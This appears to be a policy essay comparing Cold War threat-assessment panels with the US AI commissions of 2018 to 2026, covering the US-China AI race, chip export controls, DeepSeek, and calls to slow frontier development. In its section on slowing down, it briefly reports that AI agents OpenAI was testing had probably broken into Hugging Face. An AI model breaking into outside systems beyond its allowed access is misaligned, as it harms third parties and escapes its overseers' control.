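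These four panels were hand-picked, so they can't show how often such panels are wrong. People remember panels that raised a false alarm or that a disaster proved right, and tend to forget those that calmed a fear. The Gates panel shows how this can happen, because its reassuring answer led Congress to appoint another panel. If sponsors keep asking until they get a warning, the best-known reports will mostly be warnings.

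Team B and the Rumsfeld Commission both had access to secret evidence, so access alone does not separate the better judgements from the worse. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found the two technical teams of 1976 more useful than Pipes's team, and the technical teams had a real exchange with the agencies' analysts. Each side could check the other's work on missile accuracy, but nobody could measure what Soviet leaders wanted. Paul Warnke, a critic quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, thought outsiders might usefully assess capabilities but not objectives.

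Team B had no members who would have argued for a less sombre view. The Scowcroft and Rumsfeld commissions had more varied members, yet each reported unanimously, and only one report holds up well. A unanimous report can leave out the minority's estimate. In February 2001 the State Department's intelligence bureau publicly dissented from the other agencies. It said that, of the states seeking long-range missiles, only North Korea could threaten American territory with them that decade, and only if it resumed test flights. Thielmann, who reports this, had worked in the bureau and had a stake in its reputation, but the bureau was closer to the truth, as the Army and Navy had been in 1960.

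The panels differed most clearly in how they treated a rival's capabilities and intentions. The Scowcroft Commission granted that the Soviets could destroy the silos but asked why they would risk it. The Rumsfeld Commission estimated how fast a country could build an ICBM, but treated the decision to build one as already made or impossible to detect. In 1978 Hart, then on the Senate committee, had written that an intelligence estimate should list what an adversary might do and give a best judgement of what was "actually likely to happen". Team B studied intentions separately but still went wrong, because it settled on its view of Soviet aims first and then explained away the missing evidence.

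## The AI commissions, 2018 to 2024

In 2018 Congress used its annual defence bill to create the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a panel of outsiders, to advise it and the president on AI and national defence. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). In March 2021 the panel issued a report with a long list of specific requests, and it got a fair number of them. In November 2024 an older body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), asked for far more in a single paragraph.

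### Who sat on the first commission

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the NSCAI, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. Four of the other thirteen members worked for large American cloud computing companies. Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle, Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Andrew Moore ran AI at Google's cloud division. Chris Darby headed In-Q-Tel, an investment fund the CIA had set up. Jason Matheny had directed the intelligence agencies' research arm and later became president of RAND.

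The commission proposed a national research infrastructure built partly on cloud computing, which some members' employers could expect to sell. Those employers had little to gain from other proposals, such as an academy to train government technologists. Most members had built AI or bought it for the government, so they were unlikely to conclude that AI mattered less than people thought.

NSCAI reported that its members and staff had taken part in hundreds of discussions with ethicists, technologists, soldiers and diplomats. The commissioners approved the final report unanimously on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

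### A ten-year warning

The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* contains the central forecast, that China had "the might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States as the world leader in AI in the next decade, "if current trends do not change". The report also said the American armed forces could lose their technical advantage within ten years unless they adopted AI faster. It described AI as "expanding the window of vulnerability the United States has already entered", but gave no date for the window to close.

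The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wrote in its 2021 final report that American technological predominance was under threat "for the first time since World War II". That claim overlooked 1957, when the Gaither panel told Eisenhower that the Soviets had probably passed the United States in developing ICBMs.

The summary contains no figures for Chinese models, researchers or computing power. The commissioners described China as organised, well funded and determined to win, but conceded that the United States kept advantages in critical areas. Elsewhere in the report they called China an "AI peer". The ten-year horizon is close to the Chinese government's target, set in a plan published in July 2017, of leading the world in AI by 2030. That plan is good evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted, but much weaker evidence of whether they would achieve it.

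Work told the meeting that approved the report that AI tools "will be weapons of first resort, particularly between great powers" (The Debrief's *U.S. Unprepared For Coming AI Threat, National Security Commission Finds*). But the commission thought the United States could compete with China without ending joint research or all trade in technology, according to Klein's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*.

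Nobody can check the forecast until 2031. Nearly four years in, the *Gaps Analysis 2025 Report* (2025) from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which Schmidt founded to carry on the commission's work, found that the United States still led in AI and credited private companies, global collaboration and basic innovation. It also found that China had "daunting leads" in batteries and 5G networks. SCSP advocates a stronger American effort against China, so its finding that the United States was ahead in AI is stronger evidence than the same finding from a sceptic.

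The forecast will be hard to judge even in 2031, because the trends did change. The government restricted China's access to advanced chips, and American companies spent far more on AI than the commission had asked the government to spend. If China is still behind in 2031, supporters can argue that the warning worked, and critics can argue that it was wrong.

### What the NSCAI asked for and got

The commission supplied draft laws and executive orders along with its advice so that officials could act quickly. Early reactions were favorable. Defense One's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) called the report the opening of a much-needed national strategy for technology. The Computing Research Association's *Artificial Intelligence is Critical to National Security, Defense, U.S. Economy* (2021) expected it to influence policy. The association's members would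 have competed for the research money.

| Request | Position at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Non-defence AI research funding that doubles every year, to $32 billion a year by 2026 | Still in the low billions |
| Three times as many national AI research institutes | Done: from 7 in 2020 to 25 in 2023 |
| A National Technology Foundation | Not created, but the National Science Foundation gained a technology directorate in 2022 |
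| Shared computing and data for AI researchers | A pilot scheme from January 2024, with no permanent law |
| Several domestic sources of advanced chips, and a lead of two generations over China | About $52 billion for the chip industry in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment, agreed with allies | American controls from October 2022, with Japan and the Netherlands following in 2023 |
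| A Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president | Not created |
| A Digital Service Academy and a National Digital Reserve Corps | Neither created |
| A second National Defense Education Act | Not passed |
| Armed forces "AI-ready" by 2025 | A single Pentagon office for data and AI from 2022 |

The NSCAI's biggest successes were chip subsidies and export controls, though it deserves only part of the credit for either. Congress had authorised the subsidies in a defence act passed on 1 January 2021, two months before the commission's final report, and a worldwide chip shortage and states' desire for factories helped secure the money. Research funding had weaker support, and in May 2024 a bipartisan group of four senators was still urging Congress to reach the $32 billion the commission had recommended.

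Cost does not explain every failure. President Biden could have set up the White House council by executive order but did not. The commissioners had called the shortage of skilled people the greatest obstacle to being AI-ready by 2025, yet Congress passed none of their main training proposals. "AI-ready" is hard to test because the commission defined it by tasks such as designing new ways of fighting and setting readiness goals.

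One request that needed no money had more success. The commission wanted the United States to affirm that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Congress created the USCC in October 2000 as a standing commission to report on how economic relations with China affect American security. The leaders of both parties in Congress appoint its twelve members. In 2024 Robin Cleveland chaired it, and its members included the Princeton political scientist Aaron Friedberg, the former Pentagon official Randall Schriver, the former Senate aide Michael Kuiken, and Jacob Helberg, an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the American military.

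The USCC published its *2024 Report to Congress* on 19 November 2024, with the approval of all twelve members. The report made 32 recommendations and marked ten as the most important. The first was that Congress should create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win a race to AGI. The report described AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Early copies had "usurp" instead of "surpass", and several news reports quoted that wording.

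The commission said Congress should let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and should fund those contracts. It also said the secretary of defence should give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority in the system that decides whose orders suppliers must fill first. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that the rating would put the government first in line for every new Nvidia chip, and for the electrical transformers and anything else the project needed, but would not let it seize private property.

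The recommendation gives no budget, timetable or lead agency, and does not mention safety. By contrast, the commission's fourth recommendation, on enforcing export controls, specifies extra staff, data systems, a 30-day deadline for reporting licences to Congress, and a task force with its own budget.

### The requests beside 1957

The federal government spent about $77 billion in 1957 and about $6.8 trillion in 2021 and 2024. The table compares the most expensive year of each proposal with federal spending and national output in the year the panel reported. The AGI programme has no cost estimate, so its row uses an assumed cost of about 0.4 per cent of national output, the original Manhattan Project's share at its peak.

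| Proposal | Most expensive year | Share of federal spending | Share of national output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaither panel, 1957 | $11.9 billion | 15% | 2.5% |
| NSCAI research funding, 2021 | $32 billion | 0.5% | 0.14% |
| AGI programme, 2024, on the Manhattan Project's scale | About $117 billion | 1.7% | 0.4% |

As a share of federal spending, the Gaither programme would have been about thirty times as large as the NSCAI's research plan. To match it, the NSCAI would have had to request about $1 trillion a year. Pandemic relief raised federal spending in 2021, but the plan would still have been only 0.7 per cent of spending in 2019.

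According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, the NSCAI called $40 billion for AI research a "modest down payment" and foresaw later federal spending in the hundreds of billions. Even $500 billion over five years would have been about 1.5 per cent of federal spending. Ball thought the AGI programme might also cost hundreds of billions over a few years, in line with the table's estimate.

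These shares understate the country's total spending on AI because private companies were already paying for most of it, whereas in 1957 the government was the only buyer of ICBMs.

### What the commission knew about China and AGI

The research behind the recommendation was published separately as a chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). It describes the two countries as "neck-and-neck" across a range of technologies but puts the United States ahead in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power. The commission quoted an estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Engineers and industry insiders interviewed by the New York Times in February 2024 put Chinese generative AI at least a year behind, and in April Joe Tsai, chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba, said the lag was at least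 two years.

Other evidence suggested that the American lead was narrowing. Of the top 2 per cent of AI researchers, 65 per cent worked in the United States in 2019 and less than 3 per cent in China. By 2022 the figures were 57 and 12 per cent. By June 2024 some analysts thought that two Chinese models had matched OpenAI's GPT-4 on certain measures, though GPT-4 was by then more than a year old. The Chinese state had invested over $150 billion in its chip industry since 2014.

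These figures support a warning that China was catching up in AI. They do not show that the Chinese government was trying to build AGI, which the chapter discusses only in its recommendation. The 2017 plan aimed to make China a leader in AI research, technology and industry. The commission noted that when Google's AlphaGo program defeated China's best Go player in May 2017, Chinese commentators called it a "Sputnik moment". The plan followed two months later. In this account, fear led China to start a programme, much as it had led the United States to do in 1957.

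The commission held six public hearings that year and heard 59 witnesses. Nine of them testified in three panels at the technology hearing on 1 February, according to USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). The panels covered Chinese information technology in the United States, AI and quantum technology in the Chinese military, and commercial uses of new technology. None was about AGI. The transcript lists seven commissioners but not Kuiken, who later said he had proposed the AGI programme.

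The commission might have had secret evidence of a Chinese race to AGI, since it received classified briefings and put some of what it learned into a classified annex. But Kuiken told Axios in February 2025 that the country should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. That would be an odd argument if the agencies had already given him such evidence.

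### The commissioners' reasons

Helberg, who chaired the technology hearing with Michael Wessel, opened it by arguing that China, with four times as many people as the United States, could have four times the output and perhaps four times the military power if it became equally productive, "and so parity means the West is losing". The arithmetic is right, but it requires equal productivity across the whole economy. Chinese output per person was about a third of the American level even after allowing for lower prices, and matching the best American AI models would not close that gap by itself.

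When the report came out, Helberg told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power, and that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024).

Kuiken said at a hearing on the report that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" (The Washington Times (2024)). This window-of-opportunity argument holds only if the leader stays ahead. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the Manhattan Project succeeded, and the commission's own chapter describes Chinese companies building on American open models a year or two behind. The best reason to expect a lasting lead in AI is that an AGI might speed up AI research itself, so that a small lead would grow, but the commission did not make that argument.

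In the Axios interview, Kuiken said he had told his colleagues when proposing the idea that "we should assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by China's progress. He could point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose model had just surprised many Americans. In May 2025 he went further, saying "I assume that their best is behind the curtain" (The Washington Times (2025)). No evidence can reassure someone who always assumes hidden Chinese progress, though a government may sensibly guard against surprise. SAC's officers had reasoned the same way about missiles hidden in monasteries.

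Axios also asked about the danger of losing control of AGI. Kuiken answered that there were "definitely risks along the way" that the country would have to confront, and that he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese. Schriver was more worried that Americans would be "complacent and asleep at the switch as China surged ahead". A congressman had accused the CIA of being asleep at the switch in 1957.

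Like several members of the Gaither panel, Kuiken has ties to organisations with an interest in the subject. He advises SCSP and has joined an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, according to his official USCC biography, *Michael Kuiken*.

### The critics

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, searched the report on the day it came out for evidence behind Helberg's claim about China. He found that the report mentioned AGI only where it recommended building it. He read the 2017 plan as ordinary industrial policy, since its target for the size of the Chinese AI industry in 2030 was only a little above current market forecasts. He did not rule out that China was racing, but he asked why, if solid evidence existed, a report of nearly 800 pages did not include it. Helberg did not reply to his request for comment.

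Lovely also listed mistakes by the commission. It referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". Its definition of AGI leaves unclear whether a system must match people or outperform the best of them. Lovely could have added others, such as the passage on cloud computing, where the commission adds 33, 28 and 22 foreign data centre clusters and gets 81 instead of 83.

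A reader objected that a public document from 2017 is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, and that small technical errors do not affect whether AGI would matter. The first point is fair, though it leaves both sides without evidence. The second is less convincing, because the errors suggest that nobody who knew much about AI had checked the text supporting a proposal for a wartime-scale programme. Lovely replied that the commission's failure to find evidence of a race was fairly convincing evidence in itself. That would be true if the commission had looked hard, but it held no panels on the subject.

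Ball objected that the recommendation read like an insertion, since he could find neither "AGI" nor "Manhattan Project" elsewhere in the report. He guessed that some of the commissioners were testing the public's reaction. Kuiken's account supports the objection, since the idea came from a commissioner. Ball's guess looks wrong, because Kuiken and Schriver were still arguing for the programme three months later.

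Ball's main complaint was about questions the commission had not asked:

- Would very large general models give a decisive military advantage? The commission's own examples were mostly drones and target recognition, which may not need them. Of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts in the sample it cited, from 2020, 119 were directly related to AI, and the largest group of those was for autonomous vehicles.
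- Is AGI more like a bomb or like electricity? A Manhattan Project for electricity would have made little sense.
- Would the United States win a race that governments ran? Ball quoted the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought China could build a giant data centre in about six months and pool its chips there.
- Who would be in charge, would the leading companies have to merge, and could their foreign employees work on the project?

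He also doubted that ever larger models would keep bringing large gains. That doubt has held up less well than his other points, because AI has since improved quickly, though partly through the newer reasoning methods he mentioned as an alternative. The question about who would win a state-run race is the most damaging, because competing private companies largely built the American lead the commission described, and a programme that merged or directed them could weaken it.

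Kuiken answered a few of these questions in February 2025. He said the work would be done through contracts with AI companies, as he thought it had been for the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He did not explain why government contracts would produce AGI sooner than the companies would on their own, which is the main thing the programme's supporters have to show.

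Congress had not acted on the recommendation by the end of 2024. In February 2025 the commissioners were still presenting the report to lawmakers and officials. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opened with a proposal to combine the agencies that enforce export controls and sanctions.

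## From DeepSeek to December 2026: alarm, money and calls to slow down

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company financed by a hedge fund, released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had previewed its first model of this kind, o1, four months earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems in a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, against 79.2 per cent for o1, and scored slightly lower than o1 in competitive programming. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), and OpenAI charged $60. R1 was also an open-weight model, so anyone could download it and check the results.

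Few Americans outside the industry noticed for several days. Then DeepSeek's phone app reached the top of Apple's American download chart, and on 26 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote on X that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". The next day Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost 17 per cent of its market value, or nearly $600 billion, more than any company had ever lost in a day. Donald Trump, a week into his second term, described R1 as a wake-up call for American industry.

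As in 1957, the alarm came after the evidence. In December 2024, DeepSeek published its technical paper, which included the cost figure that later caused most of the excitement. The alarm began a month later, when people had the app on their phones.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

The cost figure was for V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek's engineers multiplied 2.788 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours by a rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. They wrote that this covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries. The run used 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $60 million to buy at around $30,000 each. DeepSeek later put the computing cost of turning V3 into R1 at a further $294,000.

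Many commentators compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies spend in a year, which include everything DeepSeek's figure left out. A fairer comparison is with a single American training run. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that one of his company's mid-sized models cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. DeepSeek's run was several times cheaper, which is impressive but not a new era. Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that people who had not been following the field had missed a long trend of falling costs, and had perhaps fitted R1 to a stereotype of cheap Chinese goods. He had a commercial reason to play down a rival, but DeepSeek itself stated the limits of the figure in its paper.

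R1 showed that a Chinese company could come within months of the best public American models at one important kind of task. The company used chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the American export limits of 2022, and which the United States banned from sale to China in 2023. R1 did not show that China was ahead or that the whole process of building a leading model had become cheap. Nor was it evidence that the Chinese government was running a crash programme for AGI, since a private company had built it. Investors who sold Nvidia shares presumably expected cheaper training to reduce demand for chips, but by July Nvidia had become the first company worth $4 trillion.

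Amodei, by contrast, thought that many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership were "greatly overstated", but also that R1 made export controls on chips "even more existentially important". The two views are compatible, since a company that does well with few chips would presumably do better with many. But it is hard to think of anything DeepSeek could have done that would have weakened his case, since if R1 had been poor, he could have said that the controls were working.

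Some people in the industry were warning about China before R1 gave them a reason to. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page advertisement that Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, ran in the Washington Post the day after Trump's inauguration. Its message to Trump was "America Must Win the AI War", and it linked to a letter about China's surging capabilities, with a five-point plan. DeepSeek had released R1 on the day of the inauguration, so Wang had almost certainly prepared the advertisement without R1 in mind.

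### A race with no budget

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. Officials wrote in the introduction that the United States had to win in AI "just like we won the space race". The plan contained more than 90 actions for federal agencies, including removing regulations, speeding up permits for data centres and power lines, encouraging American open-weight models, selling American AI systems to allies and enforcing the chip controls more strictly.

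The Action Plan had no budget of its own. The Gaither panel and the NSCAI had both asked the government to spend more, but Trump's advisers assumed that private companies already had the money and that the government mostly needed to remove obstacles. They had some reason to think the money was there. On 21 January, before the DeepSeek alarm, Trump had stood beside the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle as they announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years.

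In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration made a decision that is hard to square with a race. It agreed to let the company sell its H200 chip, far more capable than the H800, to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026)). None had been shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. Earlier in December 2025, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra had told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra (2025)).

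### The Genesis Mission and the private money

Trump adopted the Manhattan Project comparison, though for a different purpose from the USCC's in 2024. On 24 November 2025 he signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, an effort it called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order directed the Department of Energy, which inherited the wartime project's laboratories, to combine its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform. Researchers would use the platform to train AI models for science and to automate experiments in fields such as fusion and new materials. The department had 270 days to show it working on at least one problem.

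The order was a plan to use AI in research, not to build AGI. It came with no money, because a president cannot appropriate funds, and the work depended on what Congress had provided. In December the department announced investments of more than $320 million in the mission. A programme on the Manhattan Project's scale would need about 365 times that amount in its most expensive year.

Private companies were spending several times that amount. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to a count Tom's Hardware reported after the first quarter. That is about 2.3 per cent of American output, close to the 2.5 per cent that the Gaither programme would have cost in its peak year. The comparison is rough, because some of the money goes abroad and some pays for things other than AI. Still, the United States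 got a crash programme in AI, funded by the shareholders and customers of a few companies.

By August 2026 Washington was discussing whether the government should take stakes in AI companies as a way to share the wealth they produce. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, covered the idea.

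### The commission moves on from AGI

The US-China commission (USCC) did not repeat its AGI proposal in the public part of its November 2025 report. One of the report's 28 recommendations, on advanced technology competition, is classified and could include the proposal. The large technology goal among the public recommendations was "Quantum First", an effort to reach a useful advantage in quantum computing by 2030 in code-breaking, drug discovery and materials. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) led with that goal.

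The commission reasoned about quantum computing much as Kuiken did about AGI. It wrote that it "presumes" China is racing to build a code-breaking quantum computer and is "likely concealing the location and status of its most advanced efforts", and it warned that being first could have irreversible consequences. The assumption may be prudent, because such a machine could read much of the world's encrypted traffic, and the commission at least labelled it an assumption.

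In the same report, the commission proposed that Chinese customers rent advanced chips through cloud services instead of buying them. The chips' owners would have to check who the customers were and report suspicious activity. The chips could also be switched off, since the customers would not have them in their possession.

In 2026 the commission's worries shifted further, towards data and factories. A staff paper, USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), argued that China's open models need less computing power to deploy, and that their use in Chinese industry produces data that no American company can collect. Export controls on training chips might therefore fail to stop China from building an advantage. An August report added that American companies had nearly used up the open internet as training material, while China was systematically gathering data from businesses and machines. Two years earlier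 the commission's most important recommendation had been Kuiken's AGI programme. In 2026 Kuiken, now the commission's vice chairman, told Reuters that it was a national data strategy, according to a Chinese account, Guancha's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026).

This is closer to what specialists say China is doing. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aimed to use AI as a tool across the economy, not to reach AGI (Chan 2026). In July, Kuiken led the commission's first delegation to China in seven years, and complained afterwards that many of the meetings he had sought did not happen. The China scholar Denis Simon observed that Beijing sees the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder, and so has little reason to let Chinese technology executives talk to it. The commission therefore depends on other people's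 evidence about as much as the Gaither panel did.

The 2026 report came out on 18 November, with Schriver, another defender of the AGI programme, as chairman. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has one chapter on Chinese data and another on China's effort to control every layer of AI "from wafer to weights". It made 30 recommendations. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarised those on AI:

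- independent security tests and time-limited permits before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure, national security work or with sensitive personal data
- a certificate from exporters that selling advanced chips to China will not use up manufacturing capacity that Americans need
- a national initiative to manage federal data and treat it as an asset

An AGI programme is not among them. Congress never funded one, and the commission seems to have dropped the idea. It had also become less pessimistic about computing power. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the commission's 2026 report described Chinese chipmakers as behind Nvidia and the gap in available computing power as still significant, mainly because of export controls.

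### The calls to slow down

Until 2026, nearly everyone who warned about China wanted the United States to go faster. That summer, some of the leading companies began to say that they were going too fast. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter in July, called for a slower pace. In the same month, OpenAI found that AI agents it was testing had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

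On 12 September Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments then cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Within days Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

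Coordination was the difficult step, because competitors who agree to limit output risk breaking antitrust law, and any company that slows alone loses customers to the others. A government can solve both problems, but Trump did not want to. Axios reported that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 26 September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he promised never to "stifle" AI.

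He was more willing to talk to China. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. It also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. An incident channel is useful if an AI system does damage across a border and either side might suspect an attack, but it does not limit what anyone builds.

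The White House accord of 29 September did not either. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It partly covered Amodei's first step and left out the second. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

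The diplomacy did not reassure the commission, whose November report listed influence campaigns and cyber operations against American infrastructure that China had continued around the Trump-Xi summits. Gertz reported the findings days later in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month.

### November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote, according to Lau and colleagues. Later that month, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to curb the dangers of AI while maintaining American leadership in it.

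A scandal at Nvidia changed policy faster than the election did. The New York Times reported on 29 October that American intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Megaspeed was a large Nvidia customer already accused of helping supply restricted chips to China. Huang resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him eleven days later, after Trump lobbied its members directly.

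Chinese AI companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them in data centres abroad, which Megaspeed's business had made possible. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against the practice. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson 2026), the rule restricts sales to outside data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The leaders of both parties in the House also supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One bill under discussion would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving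 it remote access to them.

Four days after the rule, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the chairman of the homeland security committee, published a report on Chinese open-weight models. They found, much as DeepSeek's admirers had predicted, that American companies use the models widely because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* gives some of their examples: Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor built its main model on one from Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing. The two chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

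In the foreword to the report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they compared the models to Huawei's telephone equipment rather than to Sputnik. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after a 2012 warning because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to pay billions to remove it. Sputnik was used to argue for outspending a rival who might soon be stronger, whereas the Huawei comparison supports avoiding dependence on a supplier who may be weaker but is cheaper. The report attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities that Chinese companies extracted from American models by training on their answers. If that is right, Chinese companies are following closely, and this method would make it easier for them to get close to the lead than to take it.

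The remedy had some appeal for both parties. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### One rival, opposite conclusions

Before R1 existed, Andreessen had already named Chinese global dominance as the greatest risk of AI, in an essay opposing AI safety rules. The argument is that rules that slow American companies will not slow Chinese ones. It justifies going faster however large the American lead is, because any lead could shrink or vanish.

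Amodei's side accepts the premise and draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In an essay on two possible outcomes in 2028, Anthropic wrote that the democracies had a substantial lead in computing power and that their task was "largely to avoid squandering our advantage". A country with a large enough lead can slow down without falling behind. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), published on 2 December, explains why the call for a slower pace comes with a call for the strictest possible chip controls. If AI systems may soon build their own successors, and this is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept such limits only if China is slowed as well. The lead is a window of opportunity in the Killian Panel's sense, though Amodei would use part of it to proceed more cautiously.

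Critics dislike this for several reasons. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, connects Amodei's fear of the Chinese Communist Party with his belief that his company must help the United States. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented Huang's fall as a win for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies. Anthropic would also gain from controls that hold back its Chinese competitors, although it has given up revenue by refusing to serve companies with Chinese majority owners.

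Huang used China in a third way. He and his allies play down self-improving AI as one more step in normal progress. They argue that tighter controls would push China to make its own chips sooner, while selling to Chinese companies keeps them dependent. He too has a clear commercial interest.

Rhodium's estimates allow a rough test of his argument. They give the 2030 ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese firms, under two American policies and two assumptions about Chinese chipmaking.

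| American policy | Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Chinese chipmaking grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| A deal that lets Chinese firms rent through American cloud companies | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict controls on rental, smuggling and H200 sales | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If Huang is entirely right, strict controls make Chinese chipmaking grow quickly and a deal keeps it slow, so the ratio is 5 to 1 either way. If he is wrong and policy makes no difference to Chinese factories, controls leave the United States further ahead in both columns. On these numbers, the United States keeps its lead in computing power under controls, though Nvidia loses its Chinese sales and Washington loses whatever influence Chinese dependence would bring. The numbers are one consultancy's estimates, and forecasts of another country's factory output have a poor record.

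The 2027 ratio matters more to Amodei because he expects the dangerous period to come soon. Rhodium thinks strict controls would double it that year, from 6:1 to 12:1. Whether that leaves time for caution depends on how the companies and the president use it. Rhodium doesn't expect either policy to be adopted in full, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers keep changing. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill to require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models. The bill would let outsiders see how fast the companies are moving, but it would not slow them down.

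## How far China is behind in AI, and how that is measured

Amodei wants to use part of the American lead in AI to slow down. David Sacks, by contrast, thought every month counted because the lead was so short. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China". Both men were talking about capability lag, the time one country's best models take to match what another's could do earlier.

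### Turning scores into months

Researchers measure the gap by finding when the leader first reached the follower's best score. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the top score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a hypothetical leader scoring 160 would have needed 5/14 of a year to gain its last five points, so a follower scoring 155 would be a little over four months behind.

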